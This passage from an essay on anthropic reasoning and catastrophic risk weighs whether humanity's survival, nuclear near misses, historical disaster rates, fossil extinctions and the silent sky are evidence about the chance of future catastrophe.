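The arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5 is correct, and the critics accept it. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disputes how people use it. The formula describes how few catastrophes survivors should expect to find if they already know P, but people who study the past know how many catastrophes there were and want to estimate P.

Suppose the people of some planet divide their past into 11 equal periods and find one giant volcanic eruption. They know each such eruption has a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is one in two or one in 11.

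The chance of surviving all 11 periods is 39 per cent if the lower figure is true and 0.14 per cent if the higher one is, so their survival favours the lower figure by about 280 to 1. But given that they survived, a past with a single eruption is about four times as likely under the higher figure, because people who survive on a very dangerous planet have usually had few eruptions. This fourfold shift is the anthropic shadow. Together, the two pieces of evidence favour the lower figure by about 72 to 1, exactly the same ratio as if the eruptions had been harmless. The observed frequency is therefore a fair guide, and the shadow appears only if we don't count survival as evidence.

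A reader of *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* explained in the comments why the two effects must cancel. The chance of an eruption affects whether people exist today only by affecting how many eruptions there have been. Once we know that number, our existence is no further evidence about the chance. *Against Anthropic Shadow* describes a planet where each catastrophe, instead of killing everybody, may turn the sky permanently green. People there who still see a blue sky have had fewer catastrophes, on average, than people who see a green one. But it would be a mistake for them to raise their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe to correct for this, because a blue sky is itself evidence that catastrophes are rare.

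One objection is that people can see a green sky but can't observe their own extinction. A reader of the essay argued carefully that we should therefore use only the probabilities that hold among worlds with survivors, but later withdrew the argument. Thomas addresses the same worry by imagining two neighbours. Jack lives on Earth, where an eruption could have prevented his birth, and Jill lives on Mars, where it could not have prevented hers. Both know Earth's whole history, including that its people have not died out. Jill can obviously treat Earth's long survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack has all of Jill's evidence and knows only one thing she doesn't, that he is Jack, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change Jack's estimate.

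Whether selection makes evidence worthless depends on how the selection happened. In another of Thomas's examples, a researcher looks for ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, and finds that none of them has died of a heart attack. He has learned nothing about the diet, because he could have found ten such people even if the diet were unhealthy. If he had instead picked ten people on the diet at random when they were young, and all ten had reached 100, he would have very good evidence that the diet is healthy.

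For the period since 1945, we are more like the people picked when they were young. If a war had killed everyone in 1962, nobody would be studying the record in 2026, but about three billion people would still have lived before the war. A woman born in 1940 was alive before the Cuban missile crisis, however it was going to end, so she could have predicted the outcome then and can compare her prediction with what happened. By contrast, if an asteroid had struck 50 million years ago, people might never have existed. The objection is therefore less convincing for modern weapons than for the natural disasters it was invented for.

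### Picking an observer at random

How much those earlier people matter depends on how you should reason about your own place among all the people who might have existed. Philosophers dispute this, and two rules are well known. According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist, or from some group of them called your reference class. According to the self-indication assumption, you should also treat your own existence as evidence that many observers exist, so that a hypothesis with twice as many observers becomes twice as probable.

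Self-sampling usually does not support the anthropic shadow, although people often suppose that it does. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the Cold War to show this. In a simplified version, civilisation had either a 1 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of surviving the Cold War, and we begin by thinking these equally likely. If it survives, as many people live after the Cold War as before it. In the dangerous case, a random observer has a 0.5 per cent chance of living afterwards, because civilisation must survive and the observer must then come from the later half. In the safe case, the chance is 45 per cent. We do live afterwards, so the odds are 90 to 1 in favour of the safe case, and the probability of the dangerous case falls from 50 to 1.1 per cent.

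The rules begin to give different answers if the universe contains a great many planets like ours, all with the same chance of surviving a cold war. Some will then survive even in the dangerous case, so people in our position will exist somewhere in either case. The table shows the odds in favour of the safe case.

| Rule | Earth is the only planet | Many planets like Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling from everyone, before and after | 90 to 1 | 48 to 1 |
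| Self-sampling only from people who live after | 90 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Self-indication | 90 to 1 | 90 to 1 |

Survival is uninformative in only one of the six cells, which assumes a universe full of similar planets and a reference class that excludes everyone who lived before the danger had passed. *Against Anthropic Shadow* reaches the same conclusion, and doubts that anyone could say which aliens are at the "same" point in their history as we are. It also criticises the paper Bostrom wrote with Ćirković and Sandberg using a standard from his book *Anthropic Bias*. Bostrom argued there that conclusions of this kind are scientifically respectable only if they don't depend much on the choice of reference class.

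A very wide reference class has a strange consequence too if it includes people who are not yet born. If civilisation is safe, trillions of people may live in the future, and a person picked at random from all of history would almost certainly be one of them rather than one of the first 100 billion or so. Our early place in history would then be evidence against such a future, which is known as the doomsday argument. In Sandberg's version, we are exactly halfway through the list of all humans who will ever live. If the population levels off at 9 billion and people live for 100 years, humanity has about 1,100 years left. The argument is a reason for pessimism, but it doesn't depend on past catastrophes, so it would work just as well for a species with a complete and unbiased history.

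Self-indication cancels the doomsday argument, because it makes a long future more probable in proportion to the number of observers it contains. But it would also make us almost certain that the universe is enormous, simply because an enormous universe would hold more people. Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, answers the doomsday argument differently, starting from the principle that people should normally match their beliefs to the objective chances they know about. If a coin is fair, you should give heads a probability of one half, even if more people will be born if it lands tails. On this approach, too, a long run of survival is ordinary evidence of a low risk.

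### Does survival tell us nothing?

Respected researchers have claimed that survival is worthless as evidence. Thomas quotes a 2005 note in *Nature* by Tegmark and Bostrom, who supposed that intelligent observers need at least 4.6 billion years to arise. In that case, they wrote, the Earth's survival for so long would not let us reject, with 99 per cent confidence, the hypothesis that disasters typically sterilise a region like ours every 1,000 years. On that hypothesis, the chance of life lasting 4.6 billion years in any one place is 1 divided by a number with about two million digits. Someone might still be that lucky in a large enough universe, but a much simpler explanation for our being here is that such disasters are rare.

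The same claim looks worse when applied to the years since 1945. It implies that someone who thought in 1945 that the risk of extinction was 10 per cent a year would have no reason to change his mind today, even though his estimate gave us only about a one in 5,000 chance of surviving this long. Nor would he have a reason after another 10,000 years. In a dialogue on the blog Optimization Process, one character says we were incredibly lucky to survive the Cold War. The other replies that a theory which gave us only a one in 1,000 chance of surviving should lose credibility a thousandfold. This is right as long as the competing theories predicted survival with near certainty. But the Cold War may still have been dangerous, since a theory that gave us an even chance would lose only half its credibility.

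So our survival does count as evidence, but it only weakly helps us choose between the hazard rates that people seriously debate. If Thomas is right, 81 years without extinction favour an annual rate of 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent by two to one, whereas if Ćirković and colleagues are right, those years favour neither. The dispute makes hardly any difference in practice, because the record since 1945 is too short for us to learn much from it either way.

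### Two hundred thousand years of natural hazards

Caplan's argument works much better for dangers that have been around for a long time. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the age of our species to put an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from all natural causes together, including any that nobody has thought of. If the risk is μ per year, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk were 1 in 14,000 a year, their chance of lasting that long would have been about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. If it were 1 in 87,000, their chance would have been one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than that too. If we count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the 1 in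 87,000 figure becomes 1 in 870,000.

They also tested whether survivorship could have distorted these figures. A species may need a long time to develop language, writing and science, so any species able to study the question might have a long past, however dangerous it had been. In their first model, the ability to do science arrives by a single chance event. The bounds then change by less than a factor of two, even if that event would normally take billions of years, because on a very dangerous planet only species that develop science unusually fast do so before dying out. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years and science typically took a million, the few species that developed science would have a past of only about 1,000 years, whereas ours is at least 200 times as long.

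Our long survival would be worthless as evidence if science always took close to 200,000 years to develop. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, since chance affects nearly everything in biology and culture. Artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so science might also have developed much earlier than it did. Other species provide a further check, because their fate has little to do with whether we are here to study them. *Homo erectus* lasted for more than 1.7 million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. These figures all fall well within the bounds.

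Thomas thinks the correction for survivorship was never needed, because a long wait before science emerged is evidence of a low extinction rate. But he arrives at the same bounds, so the two sides agree in practice on natural extinction.

This reassurance does not extend to new technology, because the bounds hold only for risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history. Our ancestors survived 200,000 years of asteroids, volcanoes and plagues, but they never faced nuclear weapons. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make a rough comparison using President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis was "somewhere between one out of three and even". If he was right, and if only one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause human extinction, the risk of extinction in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000. That is more than four times the most cautious bound on all natural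 causes combined. Kennedy's figure was one man's guess under great strain, and nobody knows how many nuclear wars would end in extinction, but even a much smaller chance would be comparable to the risk from natural causes.

The natural record can still be useful when people have made an old danger worse. Modern travel, for example, could spread a natural disease that would once have died out in a single valley. Anyone who thinks natural diseases now have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing human extinction must also believe modern conditions have raised the risk at least 14-fold, and it is reasonable to ask them how.

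This kind of comparison isn't possible for a danger that people have only just learned to create. For nearly all of human history, nobody could have designed a pathogen, so the fact that nobody released one doesn't show what will happen when many people can. If someone makes a mirror bacterium in 2040, there will be no earlier safety record to consult. Evidence about such dangers has to come from sources that don't depend on a long history, such as near misses and smaller disasters, which leave many survivors who can record them.

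## What can the gap between possible and observed catastrophes show?

Physics seems to permit catastrophes far worse than any in human history. Governments have built enough hydrogen bombs to threaten a large part of the world's population, and biologists think mirror bacteria are probably possible. Yet nobody has caused a disaster on the scale that Bostrom calls devastation. There are three ways to explain the gap:

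- The worst catastrophes are out of reach. Physics permits them, but nobody could cause one at any realistic cost.
- They are not within reach yet. People could cause one with enough knowledge and equipment, but nobody has reached the level required.
- They have been within reach for some time, and we have been lucky.

The absence of catastrophe may have different explanations for different dangers. Luck is a plausible explanation for the absence of nuclear war, since governments have had large arsenals for decades, whereas mirror life clearly can't be made yet.

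Suppose the three explanations start out equally likely. If the catastrophes are out of reach, or not within reach yet, the chance of a clean record since 1945 is close to 1, say 0.99. If they have been within reach at a risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance is 0.44. We then apply Bayes's rule by dividing the chance under each explanation by the sum of all three, 2.42.

| Explanation | Chance of a clean record | Probability after seeing one |
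|---|---|---|
| Out of reach | 0.99 | 41% |
| Not yet within reach | 0.99 | 41% |
| Luck | 0.44 | 18% |

The absence of catastrophes over the last 81 years is evidence against luck as the explanation, but it can't show whether catastrophes are out of reach or just not within reach yet, because we would have seen none in either case. These two explanations have the most different implications for the future. If catastrophes are out of reach, the next 81 years should be as safe as the last 81, but if they are just not within reach yet, the safety will last only until somebody becomes able to cause one.

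Invented figures can illustrate how much this matters. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe in the next 81 years is 1 per cent if such catastrophes are out of reach, 50 per cent if they are about to come within reach (the "not yet" explanation), and 56 per cent if we have been lucky and the same yearly risk continues. The overall chance is then about 31 per cent. Two-thirds of that chance comes from the "not yet" explanation, which the record does not test.

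After 1,000 quiet years, almost nobody would still believe that we had been lucky with a risk of 1 per cent a year. But if technology had stood still, the relative odds of "out of reach" and "not yet" would be unchanged. "Not yet" becomes less likely relative to "out of reach" only when people gain a new capability and no disaster follows, and even then the capability required may be a little higher.

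Anyone who thinks high access barriers explain why there have been so few catastrophes can't also treat that record as evidence that we would be safe once the barriers fell. Suppose a family keeps its medicines in a locked cabinet, and its small children have never swallowed any. The better the lock explains this, the less the parents can infer from it about what would happen without the lock. They would learn more from homes that don't have one.

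### How deep are the black balls?

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt argues that the mere presence of technology can't raise our risk far above the historical rate, because people have developed many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe. He defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 1 per cent of the world's population within a decade. In terms of Bostrom's urn, people have drawn so many safe balls that the next is unlikely to be black.

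This would be a good inference if inventions were random draws from the urn. If we have drawn n balls, all white, and knew nothing beforehand about the proportion of black ones, a rule from the mathematician Laplace puts the chance that the next ball is black at 1/(n + 2). After 1,000 safe inventions, that is about one in 1,000.

But people don't invent things in a random order. They usually start with what is easy, so the technologies invented so far are mostly the easier ones. If harder technologies are more likely to be catastrophic, the safety of past inventions is a poor guide to the safety of future ones.

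If an urn holds 1,000 well-mixed balls, ten of them black, the chance of drawing 500 balls without a black one is about one in 1,000. If all ten black balls lie in the bottom half and we draw from the top, the first 500 balls are certain to include none. A long run without a black ball is therefore strong evidence against a well-mixed urn with many black balls, but it is equally consistent with an urn that has none and one whose black balls lie deep.

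Any catastrophic technologies still undiscovered are probably hard to develop, since one that was both ruinous and very easy to make would already have done its damage. They could still be close to what we can make now. Physicists exploded an atomic bomb less than seven years after discovering fission.

Besides counting inventions, Steinhardt recommends looking for technologies that resemble past causes of mass death, which either started out large, like a drought, or could grow, like diseases and organised groups of people. By this test, he considers nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens dangerous, although neither has yet killed 1 per cent of humanity. The test is much more informative than the number of past inventions that proved safe, because it can be applied directly to the next technology.

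### Nuclear near misses

We can also study near misses, when a catastrophe almost happened. People survive a near miss whether or not they would have survived the catastrophe, so survivorship bias has little effect on how many we observe, though government secrecy may conceal some.

There have been many near misses with nuclear weapons. In January 1961 an American bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over North Carolina, and a government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had stopped one from exploding. In September 1980 a worker at a missile silo in Arkansas dropped a socket, which fell about 80 feet and pierced the missile's fuel tank. The missile blew up early the next morning and threw its nine-megatonne warhead out of the silo, but the warhead did not detonate. In January 1995 Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian scientific rocket might be an American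 missile, and President Yeltsin had to decide whether to retaliate.

*How good is humanity at coordination?*, an online post, describes two reactions to this history. Some people think the many near misses show that humans can't be trusted with extremely dangerous technology. Others point out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war or set one off by accident since 1945, and consider this the best possible result.

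Part of the disagreement is about how close the near misses came to nuclear war. In a 2021 conversation quoted in *nuclear war anthropics*, the podcast host Julia Galef said she would have given many of them about a 25 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war. But there were so many that escaping all of them would then be very surprising, so she doubted her estimates. The philosopher Toby Ord agreed that such a high total risk suggests a mistake, and said very little had been written about how to assign probabilities to past events whose outcomes we know.

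If there were 20 near misses, each with a 25 per cent chance of war, the chance of escaping them all was 0.3 per cent. At 2 per cent each, it was 67 per cent. Our escape therefore favours the lower figure by about 200 to one. A reader of *nuclear war anthropics* made the same point in terms of miracles, saying that if you survived and either a small miracle or a much larger one could have saved you, it was probably the small one. But the near misses could still have been dangerous. Even at 10 per cent each, the chance of escaping all 20 was 12 per cent, so our escape doesn't rule out a risk that high.

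In *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, Dynomight (2024) does a similar calculation for the yearly risk of nuclear war. Suppose that in 1962 you thought the Cuban missile crisis had had a 25 per cent chance of becoming a nuclear war, a little below Kennedy's estimate, and you expected about four such crises a century. You would then put the risk at 1 per cent a year. If you had thought the true risk might be anywhere between about 0 and 5 per cent, your best estimate should fall to about 0.64 per cent after 62 years without a nuclear war. If you had been nearly certain that it was 1 per cent, your estimate should fall only to 0.986 per cent. Dynomight thinks nobody could reasonably be that certain about international politics, so we should lower our estimates, but only a little.

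Near misses are more useful as evidence about particular safeguards. Suppose that before 1961 engineers had believed that each of a bomb's four safety devices had a 10 per cent chance of failing in a crash, independently of the others. The chance of exactly three failing would then be about 0.4 per cent. If each device instead had a 50 per cent chance of failing, it would be 25 per cent. A single crash in which exactly three failed would therefore be about 70 times as likely under the higher failure rate, making it strong evidence for that rate even though nothing exploded. One near miss can thus reveal a flaw that might go unnoticed through decades without an accidental explosion.

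All these events happened to governments that already had nuclear weapons, so they are evidence that luck partly explains the absence of nuclear war, but they provide almost no evidence of how close anyone else has come to causing a catastrophe. For groups outside government, the closest equivalent to these events is a serious attempt that failed. Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme fell so far short of causing a catastrophe that it hardly counts as a near miss.

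### Nuclear fine-tuning

Some people draw a more alarming conclusion from the near misses, using an idea from the philosophy of religion. Some philosophers infer that God exists from the fact that the constants of physics seem finely tuned for life. Critics reply that if there are many universes with different constants, some will suit life by chance, and only those will contain observers. The nuclear fine-tuning argument applies this reply to the Cold War. If there are many worlds like ours, nuclear war may have ruined most of them, and we find ourselves in one that avoided it because most people live in such worlds.

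In one version, four of the near misses each had an even chance of ending in nuclear war, so the chance of escaping all four was about 6 per cent. Neither deterrence nor safety engineering fully explains the escapes. Deterrence, for example, gives a commander no reason to hold back if he believes the other side has already fired. A global nuclear war would kill 95 per cent of people. If such a war has happened in 95 of every 100 worlds, the five peaceful worlds still contain slightly more people than the 95 ruined ones. A person picked at random from all these worlds would therefore have about an even chance of finding no nuclear war in their world's past.

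The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that the danger was great. Everyone would find a peaceful past if the Cold War had been safe, compared with half of all people if it had been dangerous, so our peaceful past still favours a safe Cold War by about two to one. Without any selection, the ratio would have been 20 to one, so the argument greatly weakens the evidence but does not reverse it. *Anthropics made easy?* also uses Bayes's rule to argue that our survival is evidence of a safe Cold War.

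The even chances are also guesses. Giving the Arkansas accident an even chance of ending in a world war means assuming both that the warhead could easily have exploded and that an explosion on American soil would have led to such a war. Nobody knows whether it would have. If each of the four near misses had only a 2 per cent chance of ending in a global war, escaping all of them needs no special explanation, whether or not other worlds exist.

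A further weakness is that nuclear wars need not kill nearly everyone. A reader of *nuclear war anthropics* noted that if near misses often came so close to war, there should also be many worlds in which bombs destroyed some countries but most of humanity survived. Suppose the typical war killed 10 per cent of people and happened in 95 worlds out of 100. About 94 per cent of people would then have a nuclear war in their past. We don't, and selection can't explain this, so we have good evidence that limited nuclear wars were not nearly inevitable. Another reader replied that after a war far fewer people would have the leisure or the universities to discuss such questions. That would matter only if we should treat ourselves as a random pick from the people who discuss them, which is a very narrow reference class.

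### How often do smaller disasters happen?

Survivorship bias hardly distorts the record of smaller disasters. Steinhardt gathered figures on wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and compared each death toll with the world's population at the time. Since 1500, 11 events have killed at least 1 per cent of humanity within a decade, which is about two events per century. All of them were wars, famines or epidemics.

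He found that the rate falls roughly in proportion to the severity, so events that kill 10 per cent of humanity should happen about a tenth as often, or once in 500 years. At that rate, the chance of one in the next 25 years is about 5 per cent. Extending this trend to Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent gives about one such disaster every 750 years. Although rough, this estimate is based on real events, and it suggests that devastation is rare but quite possible.

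The line can't continue to 100 per cent. If it did, the risk of extinction would be one in 5,000 a year, and the chance of our species surviving 200,000 years would have been less than one in 10^17. Something must therefore make the very worst disasters rarer than we would expect from the smaller ones, at least among dangers that existed in the past. One likely reason is that wars and diseases tend to stop before they reach everybody, because people surrender or flee, and a disease runs out of people to infect.

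Older records are less reliable. Steinhardt's count of disasters that killed at least 0.1 per cent of humanity rises in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better farming should have made rarer. He attributes these rises to missing records from earlier centuries, which would mean that the true rate in those centuries was higher than his figures. But the period since about 1960 has been unusually calm. By the same threshold, he counts nine famines and five major wars in the first half of the twentieth century, but only one of each in the second half. He attributes the decline to better food production and American power, and worries that American power may not last.

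*The Lethal Reality Hypothesis* gives another reason not to be reassured by a lack of past catastrophes. It argues that the sizes of disasters follow a "fat-tailed" distribution, in which extreme events are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Most of the risk may then come from events bigger than any on record. For example, if Steinhardt's line held for even the largest disasters, those that kill between 10 and 100 per cent of people would be a tenth as common as those that kill between 1 and 10 per cent, but would kill as many people in the long run.

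The author then tries to prove from this that civilisations will perish. If each shock multiplies a civilisation's strength by a random factor that is sometimes close to zero, any single civilisation will eventually be ruined, even if the average strength of many civilisations keeps growing. The author admits that this argument proves too much, because it would doom every living thing, whatever it did. Real systems last because something repairs them between shocks, so the mathematics leaves open whether civilisation can repair itself fast enough.

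### What happened to other species

We can study extinction by looking at other species, whose disappearance didn't prevent us from existing. According to Steinhardt, the fossil record suggests that an average species lasts about a million years, and that the extinction rate rises two- to tenfold during the worst periods.

Most dangers do not wipe a species out. Prey evolve better defences, and when they become scarce, their predators starve. A disease that kills most of its hosts has trouble finding new ones. These limits fail mainly when a species has had no time to adapt to a new predator or disease that can also survive on other species.

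Between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, about a third of mammals went extinct, compared with the 4 per cent or so expected at the usual rate. The losses were greatest among large mammals, especially in the Americas and Australia, and smallest in Africa, where animals had evolved alongside people. Steinhardt relies on a 2006 review by the biologists Koch and Barnosky, who concluded that humans set off the extinctions in many places, while a changing climate affected when and where they happened.

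Many of these animals had survived earlier changes of climate. Their long survival was good evidence that they could withstand droughts and ice ages, but not that they could withstand human hunters, because they had never met any. The dodo is a more recent example. It had lived on Mauritius for a very long time without large predators when Dutch sailors landed there in 1598. People brought pigs, rats and other animals to the island, and the last widely accepted sighting of a dodo was in 1662.

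The "not yet" explanation would have been correct for the dodo in 1597. The dodo shows that a species can go a thousand centuries without a catastrophe and then disappear within one century, even though the species itself hasn't changed. The explanation may not be correct for us, since we can see some dangers coming and the dodo could not.

### A planet that formed late

Tegmark and Bostrom wanted to limit how often cosmic catastrophes could happen, using evidence that survivorship bias couldn't distort. For most of the disasters on their list, they could look at other planets. Nothing has turned Mercury or Neptune into a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years, and people would probably still be here if it had. But this doesn't work for vacuum decay, because nobody could survive to see it happen elsewhere.

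To estimate how often catastrophes sterilise a region of space, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If these catastrophes struck any given region once every billion years on average, a planet that formed 4 billion years later than another would have to escape destruction for 4 billion more years by the time it had observers. The chance of this is e^(−4), or about one in 55, so most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, so these catastrophes can't be very frequent.

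Tegmark and Bostrom write τ for the average time between sterilising events and f(t) for the rate at which habitable planets form at time t, which other astronomers had estimated from simulations. The distribution of formation times that observers see is then proportional to f(t)e^(−t/τ). Nobody knows how long intelligent life usually takes to evolve, but this distribution does not depend on the delay, which only multiplies the expression by a constant. They concluded with 95 per cent confidence that τ is at least 2.5 billion years, and with 99.9 per cent confidence that it is at least 1.1 billion. Even at the lower figure, the risk is about one in 10 million per century.

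Thomas thinks this roundabout method ignores good evidence. If survival counts as evidence in the ordinary way, we can use our region's survival for the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang. If τ were less than about 4.5 billion years, the chance of it lasting this long would be below 5 per cent, so the simple method gives a stronger limit than the roundabout one. The disagreement hardly matters in practice, since nobody is planning for a risk of one in 10 million per century.

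The bound supports the "out of reach" explanation for particle colliders. Because nature would trigger any such disaster far more often than colliders would, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from colliders at no more than one in a trillion a year. But they say the bound doesn't cover disasters that only certain technologies make possible, such as nuclear war or engineered microbes.

### The silent sky

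Other civilisations, if there are any, would provide a much better sample than one planet. The physicist Enrico Fermi is said to have asked, "Where is everybody?" *Fermi's Paradox* (Ćirković, 2009) explains that a civilisation able to travel between the stars could spread through the galaxy in roughly 1 million to 100 million years. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the galaxy's Earth-like planets are on average nearly 2 billion years older. A civilisation would have had plenty of time to reach us, or at least to build something we could see, but astronomers have found no sign of one.

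Perhaps civilisations usually destroy themselves, a possibility Sotos had in mind when he developed his model of survival times. Astronomers and philosophers often use the term "Great Filter" for one or more steps between lifeless matter and a civilisation spread across the stars that almost nothing gets through. If the filter is behind us, because life or intelligence very rarely arises, the silence doesn't suggest that we are in danger. But the filter may also lie ahead of us, possibly as a technology we have yet to discover.

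Ćirković considers self-destruction a weak explanation for why we see no other civilisations, because every one of them would have had to destroy itself. If a million civilisations had arisen in the galaxy and 99.9 per cent had destroyed themselves, 1,000 would be left. For even a 50 per cent chance that none survived, each civilisation's chance of surviving would have to be only about one in 1.4 million. It would be odd for so many separate histories to end the same way. He prefers explanations with a few shared causes, such as gamma-ray bursts that sterilise large parts of the galaxy at once.

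This objection is less convincing for a true black ball. If the laws of physics allow a technology that is ruinous and easy to make, they allow it everywhere, so it would be a shared cause too. Even so, almost every civilisation would have to find it before spreading to other stars, and almost all would have to fail to guard against it.

*The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) connects the lack of signs of alien civilisations to the nuclear near misses. A few people's decisions prevented a global nuclear war on several occasions, and those decisions may have been flukes, perhaps the result of a stray thought. If so, nuclear weapons might destroy almost every civilisation that builds them, and the filter could be "essentially absolute". But this explains our survival by the largest possible stroke of luck, when much less luck would be enough. The paper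 also notes that a nuclear standoff may not have been inevitable even in our own history, and was even less inevitable on other planets. Ćirković adds in a footnote that our survival for more than 60 years since the invention of nuclear weapons is at least vague evidence against the old idea that civilisations destroy themselves as soon as they discover nuclear power.

The silence is strong evidence against the combined claim that civilisations are common, usually survive, and spread in ways we could see, but it doesn't show which part is false. We would expect a silent sky if life is extremely rare, if civilisations are common but all die out early, or if they don't spread. Ćirković reports that life appeared quickly on the young Earth, which is some reason to think that simple life is common and that the filter, if there is one, comes later. But several steps between simple life and radio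 telescopes seem to have happened only once on Earth, and any of them could be the rare one.

*The Lethal Reality Hypothesis* leans towards a filter ahead of us, but argues that superintelligent AI can't explain the galaxy's silence, because an AI that destroyed its makers would presumably spread through the galaxy itself. The filter would have to leave behind nothing that could travel between stars.

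### Does the universe barely permit us?

The same author also has an argument for pessimism that doesn't depend on aliens or any particular technology. We can exist only in a universe that permits observers, and if we are typical observers, we should expect ours to be the most common kind. There are far more ways for a universe to barely permit life than to permit it easily, so ours probably barely permits it. The author concludes that if we leave the conditions we are used to, whether in space, in the distant future or through new technology, we should expect the new conditions to be lethal.

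The argument relies on the fact that, in a space with many dimensions, most of a region's volume lies near its edge. In a three-dimensional cube, the layer within a twentieth of the cube's width from any face fills 27 per cent of the volume. In 20 dimensions the same layer fills 88 per cent, and in 50 dimensions it fills more than 99 per cent. If the possible values of the physical constants form a space with many dimensions, and only a small region of it permits life, most of the life-permitting region lies near its edge.

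A reader of the post accepted its geometry but not its conclusion that we are at risk. Suppose stars could not exist if the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together, were very slightly weaker. Our universe would then be close to the edge, but we would be in no danger, because the strong force isn't getting weaker. Similarly, a house 1 metre from a cliff is safe if neither the house nor the cliff moves. To prove that we are at risk, the author would have to show that we are near an edge in some respect that can change, such as the climate, the food supply or the weapons people have.

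In those respects, people seem able to tolerate a fairly wide range of conditions. Our species has lived through ice ages, and in deserts, rainforests and the Arctic. The reader also thought that an industrial civilisation could probably survive in more kinds of universe than our ancestors could have evolved in, since it can make its own heat, shelter and food. If this is right, we needed much narrower conditions to evolve than we need to survive.

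Another reason the author expects changes to be harmful is that complex things have far more ways to fail than to work, so they keep working only if some mechanism maintains them. The reader replied that mosquitoes are complex too, and by this reasoning they should be very easy to exterminate. People have been trying for more than a century. Living things reproduce, adapt and repair themselves, and people can also plan.

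The author says the physical constants are only an illustration, and the warning about new technology may well be correct, but the geometry doesn't support it. Whether a new technology would kill us depends on what it does, how many people can use it and how well we can defend ourselves. We can't infer any of these from how easily a universe could have failed to contain us.
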